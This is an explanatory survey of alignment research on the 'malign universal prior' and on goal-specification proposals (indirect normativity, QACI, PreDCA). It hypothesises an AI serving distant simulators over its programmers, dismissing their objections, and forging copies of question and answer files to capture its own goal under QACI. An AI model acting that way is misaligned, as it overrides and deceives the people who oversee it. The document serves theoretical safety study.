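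Christiano was more hopeful. He thought people could correct an AI's mistakes and limit the damage if its beliefs about simulations caused only a few, though he considered even this a hard requirement because many systems could make the same mistake at once. An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation might make tens of thousands of mistakes. He called this a failure of learning and hoped the AI would stop making such predictions after a hundred had turned out wrong. He also rejected the assumption that an AI should give equal weight to every observer it might be. AIXI doesn't, because its hypotheses include simple predictors that reject the whole argument.

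Yudkowsky replied that the AI's belief that it is simulated may be correct. If the AI would be swayed only by correctly predicting millions of simulations, the distant superintelligence has a reason to create them. A safeguard that removes only false beliefs would then leave this one in place. His page recommends trying to keep any AI that is not fully autonomous from thinking about distant superintelligences. Christiano thought this was futile because humans can already imagine such scenarios.

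### Why short explanations may contain simulators

In a 2016 blog post, Christiano made a related argument that doesn't depend on counting observers. It concerns using the Solomonoff prior, the simplicity prior that AIXI uses, to predict a sequence of bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) sets out the argument in detail.

The prior penalises a program's length but not its running time, so a short program can simulate a whole universe for billions of years before it predicts a single bit. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few fixed rules. He estimates that the rules take about 4 bytes in a convenient programming language, a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life takes 8, and a rule for reading an output, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals, takes 2. Allowing for error, he puts the total between 10 and 1,000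 bytes. By contrast, he guesses that a program must be at least a million bytes long to match everything an agent has observed by the time it makes an important decision.

The figure for the starting pattern is the weakest of these. Xu bases it partly on the smallest known patterns that grow forever, which have 10 cells, and nobody has found a pattern that leads to intelligent life.

The next premise is that some of these universes contain long-lived civilisations. Evolution is a simple process that could occur in many universes, and agents that pursue goals tend to spread and take control of their surroundings. Given enough time, such agents could control most of a hospitable universe.

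They would also have a motive to influence the prior. If they discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that a short program describes their universe and that its output depends on what they do. Controlling that output would let them influence any decisions that somebody in another universe makes using the prior. Their best strategy is to predict accurately until they gain credibility, and then to give a false prediction when a decision depends on it.

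Finally, the civilisation can choose which moments to target. No method of prediction beats the Solomonoff prior across all possible sequences, but the civilisation only needs to do well on the few that matter to it. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the civilisation's own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring everything else, the civilisation gains a factor of between a billion and a trillion, equivalent to making its program 30 to 40 bits shorter. An honest program needs bits to specify which camera on which planet it is predicting, whereas the civilisation finds the camera by looking for places where an important decision depends on the prior.

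Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to these debates, compared the length of the two explanations for the case where both universes have the same laws of physics:

$$K(P)+K(I_{\text{ours}}\mid P)+K(L_{\text{ours}})\quad\text{and}\quad K(P)+K(I_{\text{theirs}}\mid P)+K(L_{\text{sim}})$$

*K* is the length in bits of the shortest description of something, *P* is the laws of physics, *I* is a universe's starting state, and *L* is the location of the agent, or of its simulated copy, within that universe. The simulators' machinery adds nothing to the second sum because it develops from their universe's starting state, so the two sums may be nearly equal. If the simulators run a trillion copies, and each weighs about as much as the original, the copies together weigh about a trillion times as much as the original.

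Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, applied the argument to a pointer in a story she posted under Xu's article. Seven wizards summon a being of great intelligence to save their world, and their spell gives it a strong desire to help whoever summoned it. The being soon masters the local physics, but it wonders why it is itself and not, say, a milkmaid. It works out that many simple universes contain civilisations with a motive to simulate a being in its position, which would explain why it has its own point of view and not a milkmaid's. The being still wants to help its summoner, as the wizards intended, but it concludes that these simulators are its true summoners and sets out to satisfy them instead.

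Another reader answered that a human in this position would also have learned to want to help the head wizard and to save the world. The reader argued that people tend to favour what is vivid and immediate when such motives conflict, and that designers could build an AI that pauses when its own motives conflict. Kosoy replied that an AI that paused at every slight conflict would never do anything. She thinks that if it tolerated slight conflicts, the malign hypotheses would win, because an agent of this kind would find them astronomically more likely than the truth.

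### Where critics think the argument fails

Xu argues that a program can predict a million bits correctly and then deviate without the deviation being written into it. The program specifies only a universe, and the civilisation that develops there decides when to deviate. Xu is replying to the objection that such a program should always have less weight than one that keeps predicting correctly, because it would seem to need more code.

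He also thinks civilisations with different aims might not cancel each other out, because weight falls so steeply with length that one simple universe may dominate a given decision. Even a hundred equally well-placed civilisations could agree to each act with a probability of 1%, giving each a hundredth of the gains on average.

It is less clear how the civilisation would know what to control. *Response to “What does the universal prior actually look like?”* argues that it couldn't know. Nothing inside the simulated universe depends on the program's output, so the inhabitants can't observe which events produce a 0 and which produce a 1. For a small machine with 80 output instructions, each with three possible effects, they would face 3^80 equally likely possibilities, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that intelligence can't reduce.

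Christiano responded that an honest program has a similar problem, because its output rule has to pick one camera out of a whole universe. He thinks far more of the possible rules would pick up a deliberate signal than would pick up one particular camera. The inhabitants could arrange star-sized clumps of matter, control the most energetic events in the universe, build a quadrillion cameras, or do all three at once. The two sides disagree about the relative sizes of these two sets of rules, and neither calculates them.

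John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that Solomonoff prediction is guaranteed, given enough data, to predict as well as the best program in any computable world, so a civilisation that keeps deviating from the truth will eventually lose all its influence over the predictions. The guarantee fails if the world contains the predictor or reacts to its output, as it does for AIXI. Wentworth therefore expects the problem to disappear once researchers can better handle predictors that are part of the world they predict.

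Christiano answered that a civilisation could deviate only on important decisions where nobody finds out which answer was right. Choosing whom to serve seems to be such a decision. An agent that serves the simulators will get no later input that proves it wrong, and if its programmers object, it can treat their objection as part of the simulation.

In *Am I confused about the “malign universal prior” argument?*, nostalgebraist (2024) argues that no civilisation inside a program can simulate someone using the Solomonoff prior, because no program can compute that prior. The civilisation could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but such a substitute would favour fast programs, and a program that has to run a whole universe first is very slow. Also, if the simulated people are running a copy of the civilisation's own universe, that copy will always lag behind the original. By the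 time the civilisation saw where its output was being read, the reading would be in its own past.

A reader replied that the civilisation doesn't need an exact simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess what will make the government trust him without building a copy of it. nostalgebraist responded that some idealisations leave out what determines the result. For example, a theory that ignores the very thin layer of air clinging to an aircraft's wing will badly mispredict the forces on the wing. Rough reasoning may be enough to influence an ordinary government, but it is less clear that it is enough when the civilisation is part of the process it wants to steer.

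*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (Wyeth, 2025) is the fullest recent treatment. Wyeth had been sceptical of the argument because he thought that if the prior gave weight to simulators, people should too, and so there would be no attack. He later concluded that the prior itself is flawed. People know that anything that makes predictions about their universe must be part of it, but the Solomonoff prior does not favour hypotheses in which a predictor produces the predictions. Its simplest hypotheses could just as well be about data from inside a star. An explanation without simulators therefore needs extra bits to place the data in a robot or a brain, whereas simulators who want to influence decisions would already be looking for decision-makers.

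Wyeth still doubts that the attack would succeed. The simulators' universe must be simple and produce intelligent life fairly early, since a very late moment takes more bits to specify. Its inhabitants must have enormous computing power and strongly want to influence other universes, and they may have to coordinate with rivals. He also expects their advantage to fade. They would intervene at pivotal moments, which have short descriptions, and only about two million descriptions are 20 bits or shorter. As these moments pass without intervention, the agent should learn that it isn't in this kind of simulation.

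Wei Dai answers that the simulators could abandon each simulation after its chosen moment and start another from an untouched copy of history, so that their total weight never falls. Wyeth grants that learning would be slow and that fear of the simulators might influence decisions for many years. He guesses that the prior is probably not malign in practice.

### What carries over to an agent with limited computing power

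The premise that depends most on AIXI is that a program's running time does not count against it. A speed prior weakens this premise because it also penalises programs by the logarithm of their running time. Under such a prior, a program that takes a billion times as long as its rival loses about 30 bits, and one that takes a trillion times as long loses about 40. This would cancel the advantage that Xu expects the civilisation to gain by choosing its moments, and a program that has to evolve a civilisation first would probably be slower still. But Xu reports an argument by Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, that fast programs could be malign too. The quickest way to solve a problem may be to search for a predictor that is good enough, and that predictor need not be the fastest one or share the designers' aims.

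A bounded agent can't run universes to see which civilisations appear in them. Christiano argued that a predictor that finds and runs something much smarter than itself is using its resources badly. Kosoy replied that the agent need only reason about the simulators in outline. The first two premises then depend on a speculative belief that such civilisations exist, which the agent could hold with more or less confidence, because their existence no longer follows from a list of all programs.

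Restricting the prior to programs of limited length and running time makes it computable. A reader of Wyeth's post recommended this restriction because it preserves a version of the original guarantee, that the total error over all predictions stays within a fixed number of bits of the total for the best program on the restricted list. Another reader objected that, under this bound, a program with goals could still save its errors for the moment that suits it. If the bound is 1,000 bits, for instance, a single disastrous answer that adds 10 bits of error is well within it.

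A limited agent may also be more exposed to its designers' choice of programming language. The civilisation in Xu's argument targets versions of the prior whose language gives its own universe a short description. With unlimited computing power, different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate, so an unlucky choice of language matters less over time. Another common reassurance is that the prior has computable approximations. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) argues that the two reassurances conflict, because the approximations don't always converge. A limited agent whose language happened to favour some simulators might therefore keep favouring them even as data accumulate.

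Kosoy thinks the attack threatens any sufficiently powerful agent with three features: a bias towards simple explanations, enough reasoning power to estimate which civilisations exist, and hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own inputs and actions. Because of the last feature, the true explanation must include rules for translating physics into inputs, while the simulators can place the inputs wherever they are easiest to describe. An agent that saw itself as an ordinary part of the physical world wouldn't need those rules. Kosoy believes this would remove most of the malign hypotheses' advantage, so the agent could safely wait until it was confident enough to act. Christiano doubted this would be enough. Waiting for confidence doesn't help if malign hypotheses have more than 99.9999999% of the probability, so the true explanation must come within about 30 bits of them.

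The motive to influence decisions and the choice of important moments carry over with little change. Matolcsi's oracle doesn't need a Solomonoff prior. It only has to believe that simulations take few resources to run and that some simulators want to influence decisions like the one it faces. But he thinks this probably won't matter in the real world for some time, and Christiano also considers the malign prior unlikely to be very important in realistic cases.

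The simulators influence a bounded agent's choice only if the agent can also predict their wishes well enough to prefer one plan to another. If it knows only that they want something, it has no reason to expect plan A to please them more than plan B. Their part of the sum is then the same for both plans, however probable the simulation is, and the agent chooses by the programmers' values.

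## The view that the goal should describe its object tightly enough to fit only one thing

An AI told to serve "whoever wrote your code" may end up serving its simulators, because the phrase fits them as well as the programmers. One response is to add detail to the goal until it fits only one thing. The AI may still not know which world it is in, but only one kind of world contains anything for it to work towards. *New(ish) AI control ideas*, a collection of safety proposals begun in 2015, expresses the attitude behind this response, which is that designers who want something have to define it and then code it, and shouldn't assume that some other approach will provide it without that work.

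### Writing a physics into the goal

The simplest detail to add is a physics. The 2017 series of posts *Acausal trade* proposes this while discussing agents that can never interact but may still reach something like a bargain, because each can work out roughly what the other would do. To keep an AI out of such bargains, designers could have it count only gains that depend on the random event that switched it on. Distant agents can't observe this event, so they would offer the same terms whether or not it happened, and the AI would gain nothing that it counts. But simulators can observe the event, because it happens inside their simulation.

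The series therefore changes the goal from human flourishing to human flourishing in a universe that roughly follows the known laws of physics, will last for at least a stated number of trillions of years, and limits how causes work and how fast information travels. The AI's utility is a constant in any other universe, so a small simulation that contains little more than the AI's own inputs can't affect its choice, however probable the AI thinks that simulation is.

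AIXI-atomic ignored the diamonds in its laboratory for much the same reason. Here the designers want this indifference, but it helps them only if they describe their own universe correctly. If the real world breaks one of the stated laws, the AI will ignore the real world and act for the sake of a universe that may not exist. The word "roughly" reduces this risk somewhat, but it also means that simulations that roughly follow the laws fit the description.

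A simulation that ran a whole universe by these laws for trillions of years would also satisfy the goal. The series accepts this because nobody could tell such a simulation from the real world and the people in it would matter morally.

According to the series, every solution also has a drawback. An AI that never acts as if it is in a simulation will act wrongly if it is in one. For example, if a booming voice came from every electron in the universe, this AI would treat it as an unlikely quantum fluke and carry on as before.

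To reduce this cost, the designers can replace the sharp cutoff with a number *r* that multiplies the AI's utility in each world. It is close to 1 for realistic worlds and much lower for miraculous or obviously simulated ones:

$$\sum_h P(h\mid D)\,r(h)\,U_h(a)$$

If the AI can't change *r* through its actions, this has the same effect as giving simulations a lower probability from the start. An AI that is in a simulation can then act sensibly once it has enough evidence. The series recommends capping utility so that a tiny chance of an enormous reward can't determine the AI's choices.

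An attacker can exploit the softer version. Suppose *r* is 0.01 for simulations, and the AI gives equal weight to every copy of itself. A distant superintelligence that would have run a million simulations can cancel the discount by running a hundred million. According to the series, designers should keep the total probability of realistic worlds well above that of simulated ones, and prevent ordinary events from changing the ratio much. The attack changes this ratio, so designers would need a prior that limits how much copies can count.

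Both versions also need a test of whether a hypothesis follows the stated physics. For the arbitrary programs that AIXI considers, writing this test is probably as hard as finding diamonds in them. "Human flourishing" still has no definition either.

### Defining a person's judgement as mathematics

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to write such a definition without referring to anything physical. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a process that would find the right values, instead of specifying the values themselves. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* summarises the idea in one line: the utility of a world is how good the author would judge it after an idealised process of reflection. Christiano wanted to turn this into a precise calculation.

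The calculation starts with recordings of a person's brain and behaviour. It searches for the simplest model consistent with the recordings and uses that to represent the person. It then places the model in an imaginary environment with unlimited computing power, where the modelled person can spend centuries thinking about what is good. At the end, the process outputs a number, which the AI tries to make as large as possible.

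An AI can raise the result of even a fixed calculation by behaving in a way that the person who chooses the result would approve of. In the discussion of *formalizing value extrapolation*, the post that introduced the proposal on LessWrong, Christiano explained that the person may use the computing power to simulate the AI. The person can then watch the AI reason, see what it does, and choose a number based on its conduct.

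*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares this definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which is easy to write down but hard to compute exactly. The AI only needs good guesses about which actions would make the result higher. It can make these without running the calculation, just as a mathematician can estimate the number of primes without listing them.

The AI's location matters much less with a goal of this kind. The calculation has the same result in a laboratory on Earth as in a simulation of that laboratory, so simulators can't become the goal's referent by surrounding the AI with copies of itself. But they may be able to do so through the search for the simplest model.

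*Hazards for formal specifications* (Christiano, 2011) had already described this problem. If a short program describes the whole universe, the best description of a person's behaviour may consist mostly of that program, with a rule for finding the person inside it, so the description covers far more than the person. Someone with much greater resources who is simulating the person and controls the person's surroundings can also control what the description outputs.

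More recordings protect against accidental errors. In *What is paul-boxing?*, a later exchange about the proposal, Christiano argued that the fragility of minds makes a person easier to specify precisely, because a slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes bad predictions and can be ruled out. But a model controlled by simulators could match every recording and deviate only once the deliberation begins. No recording could reveal this in advance, because nobody has observed a person with centuries to think and unlimited computing power.

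### Whether the AI could influence the person or understand the definition

One reader of the 2012 proposal worried that the AI could control the person's output without any physical contact. The person knows that an AI will try to maximise whatever they output, and may try to predict the AI's behaviour. If those predictions influence the person, the AI might behave in a way that leads them to choose a goal that is easy to achieve.

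Another reader replied that the program should take no input and never run the AI, so that the AI can't control it. But the number can measure the AI's conduct only if the calculation includes the AI at some point. The reader therefore proposed that the people in the calculation decide how to score the AI without simulating it, and that the AI enter only when the calculation applies their scoring method. Christiano's version lets these people simulate the AI whenever they like, so the protection depends on their caution and the definition doesn't guarantee it.

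A further objection applies even if the definition picks out the right person. Christiano had argued that the AI needn't understand the definition's exact form. People can tell that torturing humans would probably get a low number, so an equally capable AI could tell this too. A reader imagined replacing the brain recordings with a cryptographic hash of them, a short string that is easy to calculate from the recordings but practically impossible to reverse. The definition would begin by searching through all possible recordings for the one that gives this hash. It would still pick out the same person and give torture a low number, but the AI couldn't work this out from the definition alone.

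The hash example shows the difference between a definition that fits only one thing and one the agent can use. Christiano hoped the AI would realise that it could learn how the calculation would come out by watching people or asking them. To do so, it would have to identify the people the recordings came from, which again requires a pointer to something in the world. Christiano was unsure whether an AI would draw the right conclusions about the calculation from what it saw.

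Other readers doubted that the deliberation would work. A person shut away for a hundred years to answer one moral question might become resentful or ill, and give a wrong answer out of spite. Someone with unlimited computing power might create endless entertainment and never get round to the question. Christiano replied that the person would probably start by building a very pleasant environment and a community to work with. But he agreed that values might change, and said his own views on the moral importance of hypothetical people would change if he found out he was one.

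*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal formalises a way of handing the problem to simulated humans and leaves them all the details of how to work out human values. This is true, but a defender could answer that a pointer is meant to do this. The objection matters more if the simulated humans would face the same difficulties as living researchers and have no better way of resolving them.

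Christiano called his proposal the first precise goal he knew of that didn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution. In the later exchange, he said that newer ideas had mostly replaced the method of modelling the person, and that finding out what someone would do in a favourable environment was the more important part. He eventually turned to definitions based on questions about people living in the real world, who should be easier for an AI to predict.

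### Finding a question and an answer in the world

QACI (question-answer counterfactual interval) also relies on what a person would say after reflection, but it identifies the person through files on a computer instead of a model of a brain. The person receives a question file and later saves an answer file. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question file had contained something else. Leake and Persson developed the mathematics at Orthogonal, an alignment research group, in *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal* (2023).

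Suppose Alice works at an office computer. On Monday the computer saves a very large record of its surroundings, called μ₁. On Tuesday it writes a file of random bits, *q*, and Alice has until Friday to save a reply. On Saturday the computer saves another record, μ₂. On Sunday the designers start the AI, which must make a single choice between plan A and plan B.

The designers care about a different question, *q′*, which reads "return a good scoring of actions" and is padded with zeros to the length of *q*. Nobody asks Alice this question, so the AI has to work out how she would have answered it.

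The AI starts from a hypothesis that gives the initial state of a universe and the rules for running it forward. It searches this universe for a state in which a computer holds μ₁, then searches the future of that state for *q* and a later μ₂. The AI then considers the same Tuesday with *q′* in the file and everything else unchanged, and works out what happens next. Alice opens the file, finds a request for a good scoring of actions, and by Friday has written a formula that gives plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.2. The AI interprets her text as mathematics and evaluates it. It discards any text that doesn't produce a scoring of actions.

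The AI does this for every hypothesis and every possible location of the files, then takes the weighted average of the scores. Suppose the intended location has 90% of the weight, and the answer there gives plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.2. The other 10% goes to a location where a forger wrote an answer that gives plan A 0 and plan B 1. Plan A then scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and plan B scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so the AI carries out plan A. If the forger's location had 90% of the weight, plan B would win by 0.92 to 0.09.

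Alice can take longer than three days over her answer. Her formula may use the same procedure to ask further questions, so she could reply with her notes and a request to pass them to another Alice, who would open them on the same Tuesday and have three more days. No real AI could calculate all this exactly, so, as with Christiano's number, it would have to make good guesses about the result.

### How QACI weighs possible locations

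QACI locates a file with a pair of programs. Program *f* takes a complete state of the universe and separates the file's contents from everything else, which Leake and Persson call τ. Program *g* combines τ with any contents of the same length to produce a changed universe. The pair counts only if *f* can recover whatever *g* puts in. For Alice's computer, *f* would have to describe how the particles in a memory chip store bits.

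Let γ be a way of inserting contents, so that γ(b′) is the universe with contents *b′* in the file. In slightly shortened notation, the location function gives it the weight

$$\mathrm{Loc}(\gamma)=\sum_{f,g}K(f,g)\sum_{\omega}\delta(\omega)\,\frac{1}{2^{n}}\sum_{b'}\frac{S(\omega,\gamma(b'))}{R_f(b')+R_g(b')}$$

The outer sum covers the pairs of programs that insert contents in this way. *K* is larger for simpler programs, and under Leake and Persson's suggested definition, each extra bit divides it by about four. Several searches can share information, such as how to read a particular laptop's memory, so that its complexity is counted only once.

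The symbol ω stands for a state of the universe in which *f* finds the file, and δ(ω) is that state's weight in the search. This weight falls with the square of the time since the search's starting point, so a match ten times as far from that point gets about a hundredth of the weight. For each pair of programs, the search counts only the states with the highest δ, which normally means the earliest match. Leake and Persson added this rule to stop attackers from capturing the search by making their own copies of a file.

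The last part is an average over all 2ⁿ possible contents of an *n*-bit file. *S* measures how much of their past the original and changed universes share, so it favours a universe where little but the file is different over one that needs a different history. For instance, if a quantum device generated *q*, the changed universe might be another branch of the same history, in which the device produced *q′*. *R* is the running time of each program, so slow programs get less weight.

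The scheme also requires a signature on each answer. This may be meant to stop the AI from attributing answers to Alice that nobody wrote, though a reader of the post couldn't see any purpose in it. Suppose the location function *f* reads a blank part of a disk and flips a fixed pattern of bits. With the right pattern, it can "find" any answer on any computer with blank disk space, and *g* can insert other contents by reversing the procedure.

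A signed answer begins with a hash calculated from the question and the answer. Leake and Persson provisionally make the hash 2³¹ bits long, about 268 megabytes, and want it to require a lot of computation. A program that invents answers must therefore either contain the hash, which makes the program very large, or calculate it, which makes the program slow.

But the penalty for slowness may be too weak, because program *f* also has to separate out τ, which describes everything in the universe except the file. If writing out τ takes 10⁸⁰ steps, an extra 10¹⁵ steps for the hash make almost no difference. Leake and Persson say they may later find a way to check that neither the two programs nor the AI is calculating the hash. Without such a check, the signature may not stop invented answers.

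### Accidental and deliberate mislocation

The AI can look in the wrong place by accident or because someone misled it. In a naive mislocation, a pair of programs finds the file but doesn't capture what the designers meant, so inserting a new question gives a garbled result. In an adversarial mislocation, an agent arranges its surroundings to attract as much weight as it can. This agent could be a distant civilisation, or the AI itself if it wants an easier goal.

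A backup can cause a naive mislocation. Suppose Alice's computer keeps a second copy of *q*, and *f* finds that one. The AI inserts *q′* into the backup, but Alice still opens the original file and sees random bits. The computer signs her reply with the question she saw. Since the AI is looking for an answer signed with *q′*, it correctly ignores her reply.

The AI still takes this location into account, because QACI scales the weights of the possible scorings at each location of the question so that they add up to one. Leake and Persson do this to avoid penalising a location whose answer is hard to find. Since *K* is never exactly zero, some program that invents an answer will always have a little weight, which the scaling turns into full weight. If the invented scores favour no plan in particular, they only dilute Alice's answer. The designers could avoid this case by not keeping a backup,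 but they would have to think of every other such case too.

The earliest-match rule and the required order of the files work better against adversarial mislocation. Suppose the AI, once running, fills its surroundings with a billion copies of *q*, each followed by a false answer. If the copies use the same format as the original, the programs that find them also find the original, which counts because it is the earliest match. If the AI used a format those programs can't read, its copies would still come after μ₂, so the ordering rule would exclude them.

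The AI can get past the ordering rule by also copying μ₂ and placing the copy after the false question. Both searches start from μ₁, so if the forged files are a thousand times as far from μ₁ as the real ones, each loses a factor of about a million. The AI can offset this by choosing a format that takes ten fewer bits to describe, since 4¹⁰ is also about a million. The rules therefore make forgery harder, but it may still succeed if the AI can choose a simple enough format.

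Answers have less protection than questions. After the AI inserts *q′*, the changed universe continues past Friday, and on Sunday its designers start an AI too. That AI could save a false answer and sign it, because the hash uses no secret key and anyone who knows the question can calculate it. The earliest-match rule doesn't exclude the false answer, because the rule applies to one exact string at a time and the false answer has its own earliest match.

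Alice's answer has an advantage because it comes earlier. If she replies after three days and the false answer appears after thirty, the timing gives hers about a hundred times as much weight. But if the false answer's format takes four fewer bits to describe, its weight increases by a factor of 256. An earlier outline of QACI required the question, the answer and the AI to appear in that order. The 2023 formulas require only that μ₂ come after the question. Requiring the answer to come before the AI in the changed universe as well would exclude this forgery, provided the AI could reliably locate its counterpart there.

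Distant simulators can satisfy all these rules at once. They can reproduce Alice's whole week, with every file in the right order, and change only what happens after *q′* appears. They would have to match a lot of detail to reproduce the large records μ₁ and μ₂. But if they are running an accurate copy of Earth's history, this detail adds nothing to the length of the program that describes their universe.

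QACI would then have to rely on the weights it gives to different universes. It penalises a universe for the time it takes to reach μ₁. Taking a billion times as many steps divides the weight by about 10¹⁸, the square of the penalty under a speed prior. But the real universe also ran for billions of years before the file was saved. The simulators' universe is therefore penalised more than the real one only to the extent that its copy comes later, and a shorter description of that universe could compensate for the delay.

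### The doubt about hijacked simulations

Leake and Persson call this danger "hijacked sims". They considered having the answer score whole worlds instead of actions. An AI might then give the case where it is in a hijacked simulation less influence over its choice, because it could steer very little of the future there. But they were unsure how to achieve this, or whether it would help much.

The version they present scores actions, so it can't account for the lower stakes in a simulation. Suppose the AI gives equal weight to Alice's office and to a small simulation that will end a second after the AI chooses. Alice gives plan A 0.9 and plan B 0.2 because plan A would save millions of lives. The simulators give plan A 0 and plan B 1. The averages are 0.45 and 0.6, so the AI carries out plan B even if it is actually in Alice's office.

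Leake and Persson also considered making the AI locate its own action or its running code, to connect the files more closely to the AI. They doubted this would do much about the failures that concerned them. Simulators who can reproduce Alice's week can presumably reproduce the AI's code too.

They tentatively suggest replacing the average with a bargaining rule meant to make it harder for one scoring function to threaten another. This might stop simulators from gaining influence by giving terrible scores to everything Alice wants. But the simulators' scoring function would still count in the bargain, with whatever weight the location function gave it.

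## The view that the user should be found by causal role

QACI identifies a person through files, so the AI could mistake anyone who can reproduce the files for that person. Kosoy would have the AI identify its user directly, by working out which agents could have prevented the AI from existing and which of them was in close contact with it when it started. This description picks out the user by causal role, as "whoever wrote your code" does, but simulators could fit it too. Her defence against them starts by changing the kind of hypothesis the AI considers, because she thinks the usual kind favours simulations for a bad reason.

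### Describing the world from outside

AIXI's hypotheses predict its own inputs, such as the pixels from a camera. The laws of physics alone don't do this, because they describe fields or particles, as Kosoy explained in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. A hypothesis also needs bridge rules, which locate the agent in the universe and translate the physics there into inputs. These rules are long and look arbitrary, and a simplicity prior penalises the true hypothesis for every bit of them.

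An agent that reasons this way can take odd ideas seriously, such as that a constant of nature changes whenever someone throws a towel over its camera. "All pixels black" is a short description of the agent's inputs, so adding this rule takes few extra bits. A physicist would dismiss the idea at once, because nothing in physics singles out that camera.

Simulators gain from the same flaw, because they can place the agent's inputs wherever they are easiest to describe. Their hypothesis convinces the summoned being in Kosoy's story about the seven wizards, but a milkmaid in the same world has much less reason to believe it, because few attackers would target a milkmaid. Kosoy blames this difference on the being's habit of treating its own viewpoint as special.

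Her remedy is to describe each possible universe from outside, without reference to the agent. The agent then searches that universe for a place where its own code is running and checks whether the code there receives the inputs the agent has seen. Because the agent works out its location from the hypothesis, the hypothesis needs no extra bits to specify it.

Suppose the true laws of physics take 1,000 bits to describe and the bridge rules take another 500. The simulators' laws also take 1,000 bits, but their rule for reading out the inputs takes only 400. AIXI then favours the simulation by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. If only the laws count, as they do when the world is described from outside, the two hypotheses get equal prior weight. But if the simulators' laws take only 900 bits, the simulation again gets 2¹⁰⁰ times the weight, so Kosoy's schemes need further defences.

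An agent might also discover the outside view by itself, as one hypothesis among many. Kosoy thinks AIXI couldn't, because its code is infinitely long and a hypothesis that mentions that code would be too. Some limited agents perhaps could, but she is unsure whether this would help. The hypothesis would itself be a small agent trying to make accurate predictions, and it might have aims of its own.

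### Which programs the universe is running

An agent searching a universe for its own code needs a way to test whether a program is running there. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a framework by Kosoy and Alexander Appel, provides one. Each hypothesis in the framework is a joint belief about the physical world and the output of every program. For example, before anyone runs a long calculation, a hypothesis may leave the result open but include the belief that whatever appears on a certain screen will match it.

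The test compares how the physical world would look if the program output 0 with how it would look if the program output 1. If the world would look different in the two cases, the universe is running the program. If it would look exactly the same, the agent has no reason to think so. If the two predictions partly overlap, the size of the overlap determines the probability that the program is running.

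The framework is called "infra-Bayesian" because its agent holds a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each plan by its worst expected result within the set. The test depends on this because, with a single distribution, the test would count more or less every program as always running. The two suppositions are meaningful only if the agent is uncertain about a program's output without committing to particular odds.

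The agent finds itself in the same way. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, it considers its own program with a red room as input. It supposes first that the program would raise the left hand, then that it would raise the right. If the world would differ between the two cases, someone in that world is running the program on a red room, so the agent should expect to see one.

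Under this test, it doesn't matter how many copies of a program are running. Kosoy argues that the number isn't well defined. Two servers in different rooms may seem to run two copies, but it is less clear that two servers side by side do, or one computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. The distant superintelligence that simulates a million AIs relies on its simulations outnumbering the original, so an agent that doesn't count copies is immune to that part of the attack. The agent may still believe in the simulations for other reasons.

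A critic objected that the test would count programs as running when they are not. Suppose one program searches for a contradiction in a theory and another searches for a proof that there is none. If one succeeds, the other must fail. Running only the first would therefore make the world depend on the output of the second, and the test would count both as running. Kosoy replied that the cases people care about involve far more than one bit of information. A room with a person in it contains everything the person would do at every moment, and a program that outputs a single related bit doesn't contain any of this.

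The framework also gives the agent a fixed vocabulary for its values. De Blanc's agent had to translate its goal whenever its model of physics changed, but a goal about which programs are running and what they output can stay the same whether those programs run on atoms or on fields. Kosoy assumes this vocabulary is the right one rather than deriving it from anything more basic, and a goal about diamonds would still need to be translated into it.

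The original version had a serious drawback as a way to represent human values. It required that running more programs never make things worse, which made the destruction of the universe the worst possible outcome, though people can easily think of worse ones. Kosoy later replaced the condition that caused this with a weaker one that doesn't, and an edit to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of her research programme, calls the solution seemingly satisfactory.

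### From precursors to a user

PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) uses these tools to find out whom the AI should serve. For each hypothesis, the AI lists the agents that could have prevented the AI from existing, which Kosoy calls its precursors. It discards the hypothesis if any precursor looks like an alien simulator. In the remaining hypotheses, it identifies the user, infers what the user wants and acts on it.

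An agent H is a precursor of the AI if H could have acted in a way that prevented the AI's code from running. The engineer who pressed the start button qualifies, and so does a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. Simulators qualify in any hypothesis where they could have declined to run the simulation. A person whose existence depends on what the AI does can't be a precursor, which stops the AI from creating someone with convenient wishes and serving that person.

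The definition fails if a hypothesis directly specifies that the engineer pressed the button. Supposing that she didn't press it contradicts the hypothesis, and the framework doesn't clearly determine what would have followed. Kosoy addresses this by also considering slightly vaguer versions of the hypothesis, in the hope that some of them leave the engineer's choice open.

Suppose instead that the AI's code runs both in Alice's laboratory and in a distant simulation. If Alice had kept her AI switched off, the code would still have run in the simulation, so under the literal definition neither she nor the simulator is a precursor. The result changes if the simulator copies only AIs that it predicts somebody will build. Alice could then have prevented both runs, while the simulator could have prevented only its own, so only Alice is a precursor. Kosoy lists possible major conceptual holes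 in the definition among her main concerns about PreDCA.

The next step sorts precursors into benign, malign and irrelevant. Humans count as benign. Animals and earlier AIs count as irrelevant, as do any real aliens who could have invaded Earth long ago but didn't. Without the exception for aliens, the AI might discard the true hypothesis because it contains them. Kosoy suggests that the classifier could use each precursor's intelligence and computing power, along with a rough model of humans based on neuroscience. A simulation run by humans would pass this test because its simulators would count as benign.

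The original outline has the AI serve a combination of all its human precursors, who might include everyone who ever lived and could have changed history. Kosoy later proposed a way to narrow these precursors down to the user, based on how quickly two agents can affect each other. Suppose the AI had taken a random action at some moment. If an agent's later observations would carry information about that action, the AI can affect that agent. The same test with the roles reversed shows whether the agent can affect the AI.

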